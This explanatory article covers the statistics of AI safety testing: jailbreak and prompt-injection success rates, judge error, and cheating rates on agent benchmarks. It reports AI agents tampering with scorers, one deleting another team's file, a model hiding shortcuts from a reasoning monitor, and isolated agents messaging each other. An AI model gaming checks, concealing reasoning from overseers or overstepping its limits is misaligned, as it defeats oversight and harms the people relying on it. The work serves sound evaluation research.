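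They give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each published rate measures its own probability accurately. Adding targets does not help meet either condition.

The choice of test requests can undermine the validity of an attack success rate. An earlier comparison of 17 attack methods used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, ten of them about political activities. It reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's rules against such use. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against those rules. They judged that answering one would clearly break the rules, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several only asked whether the model could do something. The models may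 have answered so often because there was little reason to refuse.

### One success in k attempts

Many studies count a target as broken if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the target breaks with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, this is 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392, although the model is equally safe in all three cases. (Requiring a model to be right every time has the opposite effect and lowers its score as k grows.)

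The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison, examined by Chouldechova and colleagues, in which researchers reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. They generated 392 responses per target with their own method and picked the most promising, but generated only one per target with the established method. The 58-point gap therefore doesn't show which method is better.

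Repeating a request can be enough to produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and at least one response counted as a success for 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on this model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% depends on a setting that makes answers unusually varied. Some of the requests, such as the political ones, were harmless. Even so, anyone who proposes a new method should show that it beats sending the unmodified request the same number of times.

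Changing the number of responses allowed per target can also reverse a ranking of attack methods. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested two methods on 50 targets with the model Vicuna. The first method had a success rate of 64% with up to 25 responses per target, and the second had a rate of 32% with one response. When both could use at most five responses, the first method's rate was 16% and the second's was 66%. The five-response limit also cut the first method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

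### Targets that differ in difficulty

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that all targets are equally hard. Suppose that one target in ten has a 10% chance of breaking on each attempt and the other nine can't be broken. The average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 100 attempts on each target break only 10% of the targets, rather than the 63% the formula gives. Further attempts on a target that has already broken add nothing to the score, so applying the formula to an average p gives too high a rate whenever targets differ.

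The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the success rates of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) against this model at one, ten and 100 attempts. The table compares these rates with those expected under three assumptions about the targets, all of which give the measured rate for one attempt.

| Attempts | Measured | All targets equally hard | 63% of targets at 7.5% per attempt, the rest unbreakable | Beta distribution |
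|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 63% | 84% |

The assumption that all targets are equally difficult is clearly wrong here. Predictions from the other two assumptions match at 100 attempts but differ by 21 percentage points at 1,000. The assumption that some targets are unbreakable fits the ten-attempt figure better, but three numbers are too few to choose between the two. Attempts are also not independent if the attacker learns from failures.

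The last column uses the approach of Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the chances of success per attempt follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of targets still unbroken after k attempts then falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α), much more slowly than under equal difficulty. In the table α is 0.37, so ten times as many attempts leave a little under half of the unbroken targets standing. A smaller α means slower growth in the success rate. (The paper states the reverse at one point, which contradicts its own formula.)

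Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 159 targets and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Across twelve combinations of attack method, model and judge, their predictions were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is a target's observed success rate and k is the number of attempts, was off by 12 points. Its predictions are too low because the formula gives zero for any target with no successes in the first 100 attempts. A target with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% probability of showing no successes in 100 attempts, but 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one.

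They also found that one method had a higher success rate than another after one attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but a lower rate after fifteen. Neither method is stronger in general, so a ranking needs a stated number of attempts or, better, a curve showing the success rate at each number of attempts.

### What an imperfect judge does to the rate

Someone also has to decide whether each response contains forbidden output. With thousands of responses, that judge is usually a program or another language model. Let p be the true success rate, TPR the true positive rate (the share of real successes that the judge recognises) and FPR the false positive rate (the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes). The judge then reports

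observed rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

When the true attack success rate, p, is small, almost all responses are failed attempts, so false positives can make up most of the observed rate. With p at 1%, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the observed rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%. Roughly 85% of the recorded successes are false positives.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

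p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. The paper estimates the two error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, and its confidence interval accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction matters most at low rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it for a different task, judging whether two peer reviews make the same criticism. The judge had a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%. With those error rates, the correction lowers an observed rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves an observed rate of 20% at 20%, because missed cases and false alarms cancel.

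False positives build up when one success in k attempts is enough to count a target as broken. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of targets as broken after 50 failed attempts on each, if its mistakes are independent. After 100 attempts, the figure is 63%. A perfectly safe model scored by this judge would get the same score as a model with a real 1% chance of failure per attempt scored by a perfect judge.

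Their experiments show how far judges can disagree. One attack method scored 96.0% across three models when a program counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. It scored 2.7% when the language model Qwen3 rated how specific and convincing the responses were. The method ranked first of eight under the keyword program and last under Qwen3. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses they inspected merely restated the request. The keyword program measures whether a model refuses, not whether it helps. But nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting, so 2.7% may not be the true rate.

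*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with 6,642 human labels. An automatic judge had flagged all the responses as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. Both results cover only responses flagged by the first judge. This leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, but the flagged responses are the ones counted as successful attacks. In one example, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for the share of false alarms.

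### When the errors exceed the difference

In this invented example, model B has twice model A's true success rate, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes for both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 2% | 4% |
| Observed, with an FPR of 5% for both | 6.7% | 8.4% |
| Observed, with an FPR of 7% for A and 4% for B | 8.7% | 7.4% |

When the judge has the same error rates for both models, the observed difference in attack success rate is (TPR − FPR) times the true difference, here 0.85 × 2 points, or 1.7 points. B still looks worse than A, but no longer twice as bad. When the judge's false positive rates differ between the models, A looks worse than B, because the 3-point difference in those rates outweighs the true difference of 2 points.

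Two systems with the same true attack success rate can get different measured rates even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second.

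Two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models. In another case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. Unless the two judges used different definitions of success, at least one ranked the models wrongly.

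Correcting the rates requires knowing the judge's error rates precisely. Suppose people label 200 attempts on model A as failures, and the judge counts ten of them as successes. The estimated false positive rate (FPR) is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.7% to 9.0%. If the observed attack success rate is 6.7%, the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 4.6%, too wide a range to tell A from B. Estimating the FPR to within half a percentage point would take about 7,300 labels.

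### Changing the judge under one setup

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), at the Norwegian research institute Simula, studied how much the choice of judge matters in a related kind of test. Their paper, *When No Benchmark Exists*, describes a tool in which one language model, the auditor, questions the model under test, and another, the judge, rates the conversation to produce a safety score from 0 to 100. They swapped the models in all three roles on eight Norwegian scenarios and measured how strongly each role affected the score. On a scale from 0 to 1 (partial η²), the effect was 0.52 for the model under test, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The three effects don't have to add up to 1, and the last two are too close to rank.

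Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* concludes that the judge affects a model's absolute score more than it affects a comparison of two models under the same setup, because some of a judge's habits shift both scores in a similar way. The formula for the observed rate has a similar property. It can be rewritten as FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), so if the TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the first term cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The difference shrinks by the factor TPR − FPR but still favours the right model. This reasoning doesn't extend to changing the auditor, since different auditors bring out different behaviour. A very strong auditor pushed the scores of all the safe models so low that the differences between them disappeared.

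The evidence that the judge's effect cancels is indirect. The more capable judges usually agreed to within one step on a five-step severity scale, and rarely disagreed about whether a failure was critical. But Gautam and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect cancels, and they treat a test with a new judge as a new instrument.

A weak judge can also make the comparison unreliable. The smallest judge tested gave a mild or passing grade to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as severe. The two larger, recommended judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it graded the cases again. These percentages measure disagreement with GPT-5's original grades, not with human grades.

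A judge can rank two models in the wrong order if it makes different errors on each. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found this on biology questions with an answer key. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models increased the apparent deficit to 33 points. A method that used human labels for each model separately ranked them correctly but estimated Gemma 3's lead at 14.9 points, about three times the actual lead.

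Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between the two values with an interval. A low TPR − FPR means that the correction is unstable, and a large difference means that the models should not share one correction. The uncorrected rate is biased even if the judge passes both checks, so someone who needs the rate itself, for example to decide whether it is below a limit, should use the corrected one.

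### What a comparable report states

To compare two attack success rates, a reader needs to know the targets and how the testers chose them, the number of attempts per target, and how the testers combined the attempts into one result. The reader also needs to know which judge scored the attempts, its version, instructions and pass mark, and its error rates against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for those error rates separately for each model and attack method. Nguyen and colleagues add a baseline in which testers send the unmodified requests to the same model the same number of times.

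Targets should specify the setting in which the model works. According to VentureBeat, prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% rate to 57.1%.

Attack success rates in developers' safety documents are still hard to compare. A VentureBeat table shows that Anthropic published rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at several numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. If developers kept every response and verdict, others could calculate the rate for fewer attempts or rescore the responses with a better judge. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing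 records were not detailed enough.

### Rough rates as a way to find problems

A quick test with a rough judge can be enough for the many testers who only want to find weaknesses and don't need to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof". One success that a person has checked proves that a safeguard can fail, whatever the exact rate. Checking a false alarm takes only as long as reading the response.

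Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 once each, and all three of their judges recorded a success rate of zero. When they sent each request 100 times, the judges recorded 100%, 80% and 50%, and one researcher's informal reading gave about 42%. These figures vary far too much for comparing Llama 2 with another model, but they all show that a single refusal was a poor guide to what the model would do if asked again.

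A rough test that finds no successful attacks is much weaker evidence than one that finds some. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge detected only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people found. In one batch it reported no failures, and no correction can recover the true rate from that result. A developer who gets such a result from an untested judge should have people read a sample of the responses before relying on the safeguard.

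## Cheating rates and other rare failures

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

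The test has 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, so each model had at least 125 runs. The published rate is the average of the rates in the 25 scenarios. With five runs per scenario, one run with cheating adds 20%/25, or 0.8 points, so GPT-6.2 Astra may have cheated only once. (Some scenarios probably had more than five runs, because 4.1% is not a multiple of 0.8%.)

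### Which gap is larger

| | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rates | 0.8% and 4.1% | 50.9% and 62.8% |
| Difference | 3.3 points | 11.9 points |
| Ratio of cheating rates | 5.1 | 1.2 |
| Odds ratio | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Ratio of honest rates | 1.03 | 1.3 |

The difference in rates between Grok and Gemini is more than three times the difference between GPT and Claude, but the ratio between GPT's and Claude's rates is much larger than the ratio between Grok's and Gemini's.

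The ratio also depends on whether one counts failures or successes. GPT-6.2 Astra was honest in 99.2% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 95.9%, so the ratio is 5.1 for cheating rates but only 1.03 for honesty rates. Both "80% less cheating" and "3% more honest runs" accurately describe GPT-6.2 Astra's result relative to Claude Fable 5.2's.

The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so the odds of cheating are 0.041/0.959 for Claude and 0.008/0.992 for GPT. Dividing Claude's odds by GPT's gives an odds ratio of 5.3. Counting honest runs instead gives 1/5.3, which carries the same information. Odds ratios also never lead to impossible rates. Doubling a rate of 60% would give 120%, but doubling its odds gives a rate of 75%.

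But few people think in odds, and many readers will mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. This does little harm when failures are rare, but for Grok and Gemini it would make a factor of 1.2 look like 1.6. Odds ratios are useful inside statistical models such as NIST's, which work with log-odds, but for most readers it is better to convert the results back into rates.

### When to subtract and when to divide

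The difference between two models' rates shows how many incidents per task switching models would prevent. If a company gives agents 10,000 tasks like Gray Swan's, replacing Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra would prevent about 330 incidents, and replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Grok 4.7 would prevent 1,190. A company that knows how many such tasks it has and what an incident costs should use the difference in rates to compare models.

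But a company's own tasks may offer far fewer opportunities to cheat than the test scenarios. If only one task in 100 offers an opportunity, switching from Claude to GPT prevents about 3 incidents rather than 330. The ratio is still 5.1, because both models' cheating rates fall by the same factor. A ratio is therefore better for comparing models when nobody knows how often users will run into the situation being tested.

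This works only if the models react to real opportunities as they did in the test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but cheated more often on harder versions, so a ratio measured on easy tasks may not hold for difficult ones.

A blog post, *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance*, argues for comparing error rates by their ratio, because going from 4% to 2% halves the mistakes that users see, while going from 80% to 78% is "a drop in the bucket". But if every mistake does equal harm, the two improvements are equally valuable, because each prevents 20 mistakes per 1,000 uses. The ratio is a better guide when a product needs a low error rate to be usable, since a model that fails 78% of the time is probably no more useful than one that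 fails 80%.

A ratio can also hide the absolute size of an improvement. Cutting the error rate from 80% to 40% and cutting it from 2% to 1% both halve it, but the first prevents 40 times as many mistakes. The post therefore recommends publishing the original scores along with the ratio.

### "X% fewer errors"

CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised medical trials, also recommends giving both an absolute and a relative effect for outcomes that either happen or don't. According to the explanation published with its 2010 version, neither gives a complete picture alone, and doctors and lay people tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative one. Suppose one drug cuts the risk of a stroke from 20% to 10% and another cuts it from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Both halve the risk, but doctors need to treat 10 people with the first drug to prevent one stroke, and 10,000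 with the second.

AI developers often put the relative figure first. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) reported that the main model gave 44% fewer responses with a major factual error than GPT-4o. The rate fell from 20.6% to 11.6%, so more than one response in nine still had a major error. The card also reported a 26% reduction in the share of factual claims with any error, from 12.9% to 9.6%. Both reductions are correct, but a company that publishes only one can choose the more impressive figure.

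*Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports both the absolute and relative effects of a simple change that made its test environment harder to exploit. The change reduced cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%. From these figures, readers can calculate that the rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

A claim of "50% fewer" failures also requires observing enough failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a test needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful requests, the chance is 23%. Detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, also a halving, requires about 37,000 prompts per model. A developer who claims to have halved the rate of a rare failure after a few hundred tests probably can't tell the improvement from luck.

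### Rates with different denominators

A failure rate can also mislead if its denominator doesn't match the reader's question. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. With ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% counting only passes without cheating. Cheated passes therefore made up 15.4% of attempts, which is how often agents passed by cheating, and 37.1% of passes, which is the figure to use when deciding whether to trust a pass.

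Kouremetis compares the 37.1% with 3.4% of successful runs in one earlier study and 0.3% of all logs in an earlier NIST study. Only the 3.4% has the same denominator as the 37.1%. The closest match for NIST's 0.3% is the 15.4%, which is about 50 times as high, while the 37.1% is about 120 times as high.

Developers' documents can also mix denominators. Kaur points out that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported harmful output for four of 328 prompts, although the testers had sampled five responses per prompt. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more to them. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, but if one was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

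Some percentages can't be read as failure rates. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, of which 6.0% involve reward hacking. The 6.0% is a share of complaints, and nobody counted the tasks that produced no complaint. If twice as many people used agents, the reports could double without any change in the agents.

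Google described a more serious case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

How the total changed depends on the denominator of the last two figures. If they are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, and it took 1,000 before the penalty, the numbers are as follows.

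| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly discussed | 888 | 346 | −61% |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 198 | +77% |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 544 | −46% |

In this case the model took fewer shortcuts, but the improvement was smaller than 61%, and the number of hidden shortcuts rose. If the two figures are instead shares of all tasks, hidden shortcuts more than tripled, and the total fell only if the model had openly discussed shortcuts on more than 41% of tasks beforehand.

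A monitor that only reads a model's reasoning would report a 61% improvement in both cases. Google cites this episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Even without such a penalty, such a monitor misses some cheating. In Thaman's benchmark, the models explicitly justified their cheating in only 72% of cases.

### No failures in n runs

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

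p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, or 2.996. Finding no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites 1995 advice that surgeons and other doctors report such a limit for complications that have not yet occurred.

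*Scoring What Matters* (2026) notes that an ordinary bootstrap interval, like the normal approximation, can shrink to zero width when every result is zero. This happens because resampling from results with no failures never produces a failure.

Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 29,956 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If one run fails, the number rises to about 47,400. A model that meets the standard can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 runs without a failure. If its true rate is 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

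The unit matters for agents, since a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 steps is a failure rate of about 1% per 100-step task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that a record with no failures puts an upper limit on the risk of a long series of tasks only when combined with a model of how much harm each failure does.

A clean result also means little if the test would rarely expose a bad model. Kaur recommends running the same test on a model known to have the problem. Suppose a team of testers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeded against 85% of safe models, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Gray Swan's high rates for Grok and Gemini similarly show that the scenarios can provoke cheating, but another model may still have behaved well because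 it recognised the test.

### Very small counts

A ratio of two rates is unstable when either rate comes from only one or two failures. If GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in one of 125 independent runs, the 95% interval for its rate is 0.02% to 4.4%, which includes Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1%. One more run with cheating would have doubled Astra's rate to 1.6%. The ratio of Claude's rate to Astra's would have fallen from 5.1 to 2.6, but the difference would have fallen only from 3.3 percentage points to 2.5.

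CAISI, NIST's evaluation centre, found three instances of cheating by GPT-5 on 40 cybersecurity tasks, one by o3 and none by other models. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 cheats more often than o3. If the two were equally likely to cheat and had equally many attempts, four instances would split at least this unevenly 62.5% of the time.

A small number of attempts can still be enough to show a very large effect. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) asked OpenAI's Astra model to play chess in a test of its "ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang defined ability as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that all five attempts without the program would fall in the group given the definition is 1 in 53,130.

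The five attempts give a much looser estimate of how often Astra would still cheat under the new wording, with an upper limit of 45%. The 3/n shortcut gives 60%, but it is accurate only for larger n. Hoang mainly argues that the original results may not show cheating at all, because a model that OpenAI trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. Changing the definition of cheating can therefore change the measured rate by far more than any statistical error.

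### What 25 scenarios can support

Suppose a model never cheats in 125 runs, five in each of 25 scenarios. The upper limit on its average cheating rate in those scenarios is 2.4%. The limit is higher for similar scenarios in general, because a model that behaves well once in a scenario will probably do so again. If the five runs in each scenario always had the same result, there would be only 25 independent results, and the limit would be 11%.

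Most cases lie in between. Statisticians divide the number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the 125 runs are equivalent to about 42 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 7%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a model that describes the correlation directly.

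As with benchmark questions, more runs of the same scenarios hardly help. With 1,000 runs of each and the same correlation, 25,000 runs give only as much information as 50 independent ones. No number of runs of these scenarios could support a general claim of a 1 in 10,000 rate, because the scenarios may not include the situation that causes the failure. If a model always cheats in 4% of possible scenarios and never in the others, a random sample of 25 has a 36% chance of containing none of the scenarios where it cheats.

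The tracker's published intervals are fairly wide. Faisal gives 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. An interval from 140 independent runs would be about this wide. It is narrow enough to separate Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, but too wide to rank Opus 5.5 reliably among the best models.

Runs also depend on each other if agents can communicate. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a network experiment with 256 agents in which 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One agent's decision to cheat can therefore lead many others to cheat. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages although they were supposed to be isolated. Anyone who treated them as 1,200 independent runs would have been far too confident in the result.

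### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that exact limits require enormous samples when failures are very rare. Forecasters try to use fewer samples by working with probabilities instead of counts. For example, a tester with access to a language model's next-word probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if the model never gives it.

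Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each of a limited set of requests, looked at how the largest of these chances grew as they added requests, and extended the trend to up to a thousand times as many requests. The method focuses on the largest values because a service's first failures will probably come from its few riskiest requests. Like the Beta distribution that Feng and colleagues fitted to repeated attacks, it relies on the trend continuing beyond the data.

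Checking forecasts of rare failure rates requires a choice of error measure. Suppose the true rate is 1 in a million. Forecasts of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of ten, so their logarithmic errors are equal. The absolute error of the high forecast is ten times that of the low one. But a company that handles a billion requests and trusts the low forecast will expect 100 failures and get 1,000.

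*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimating a failure rate can hide real failures, while overestimating it causes false alarms and sends auditors to the wrong places. It proposes a family of scoring rules that let an evaluator choose how much more to penalise one kind of error than the other. Someone still has to decide how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm, and the answer will be very different for a model that might help with a weapon than for one that sometimes deletes a temporary file.

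### Audits that may stop at any time

The limits so far assume that the evaluator fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice, developers look at results as they come in and stop when the results seem good enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, warn that someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every result will eventually reject a true hypothesis.

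One solution is to treat the audit as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the failure rate is below u. After each run, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(u − f),

where f is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the true rate is u or higher, the capital does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore stop as soon as it reaches 20 and state with 95% confidence that the rate is below u. The table shows how many runs this takes for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

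| Size of the bet, λ | Runs needed with no failures | Extra runs for each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.5 | 60,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.1 | 300,000 | 10,500 |

With the largest bet, being able to stop at any time has almost no drawback if no run fails, but a single failure loses nearly all the capital. An auditor who expects a few failures should bet less.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. A developer can often fix a known problem or plan for it, so the remaining worry is that the next session will produce a new kind. The classic estimate of this chance, from 1953, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 30 kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that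 the next session produces a new kind is about 3%.

That estimate carries no guarantee if someone checks it repeatedly. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit that has a 95% probability of holding throughout the audit. Most failures are new early in testing, which would ruin a gambler who started betting immediately. Li and colleagues therefore divide the capital among many gamblers who start at different times, and average over many bet sizes.

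A test of the method used about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind was below 10%, which is a lot of testing for a weak claim. The method still gave tighter limits than a standard method that is valid only at one fixed time.

Human labels are often the most expensive part of an evaluation, so Li and colleagues also tested a version in which a cheap automatic judge labels every session and people check a random sample. It needed only 896 human labels but 8,943 sessions. This version is worthwhile if running the agent costs less than having an expert read the result.

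The guarantee depends on how finely the auditor divides failures into kinds. If "deleted a file" and "deleted a database" count as the same kind, the auditor stops finding new kinds sooner and ends the audit earlier, even though the agent is no safer. The test sessions also have to resemble real use, or differ from it in a way the auditor can correct for.

Zhou and colleagues study auditors who look for weak spots, for example by choosing more questions on topics where a model has already done badly. In simulations of a model with a known weakness in chemistry, an auditor who knew where to look needed only about 15 to 25 questions to prove the weakness. Auditors who spread their questions evenly over the known topics, or fixed their plan in advance, often passed the flawed model. These passes were statistically correct, because a pass meant only that the auditor's own strategy would not find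 the weakness.

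## Accuracy requirements in the EU AI Act and the margin for uncertainty

An auditor has to pass or fail an AI system, and the EU AI Act makes this decision a legal duty for high-risk systems. These include AI used in education, law enforcement and public services, and AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently for as long as they are in use.

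The Act sets no minimum accuracy and names no metric. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that EU product laws usually state the result to achieve and leave the technical details to standards. "Accuracy" in Article 15 means how well a system does the task it was designed for, not only its share of correct answers. The developer chooses the metrics, justifies them in the technical documentation, and gives the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people. The developer must also declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. In most cases, developers assess their own systems.

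### Dates and standards

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. This amending law took effect a week before the original date and left the wording of Article 15 unchanged.

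The law attributes the delay to standards and national authorities not being ready on time. In January 2026, the European standards bodies were still drafting the standard on accuracy, prEN 18229-2. Once the EU adopts it, authorities will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the accuracy requirements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standard to cover how to select and validate metrics, but not which error rates are acceptable, because standards bodies usually avoid such questions.

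Some systems may be exempt for longer. If a developer lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. By August 2027, the European Commission must also specify where it will limit requirements such as those in Article 15 because other product laws protect people equally well.

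### The metric

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in pictures of moles. One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare that a program could score about as high by calling every mole healthy. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 moles, 20 of them melanomas. It compares a program that calls every mole healthy with a detector that finds 18 of the melanomas and wrongly flags 300 healthy moles.

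| | Calls every mole healthy | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Recall (share of melanomas found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of flagged moles that are melanomas) | undefined | 5.7% |
| Balanced accuracy (average of recall and the share of healthy moles cleared) | 50% | 93.5% |

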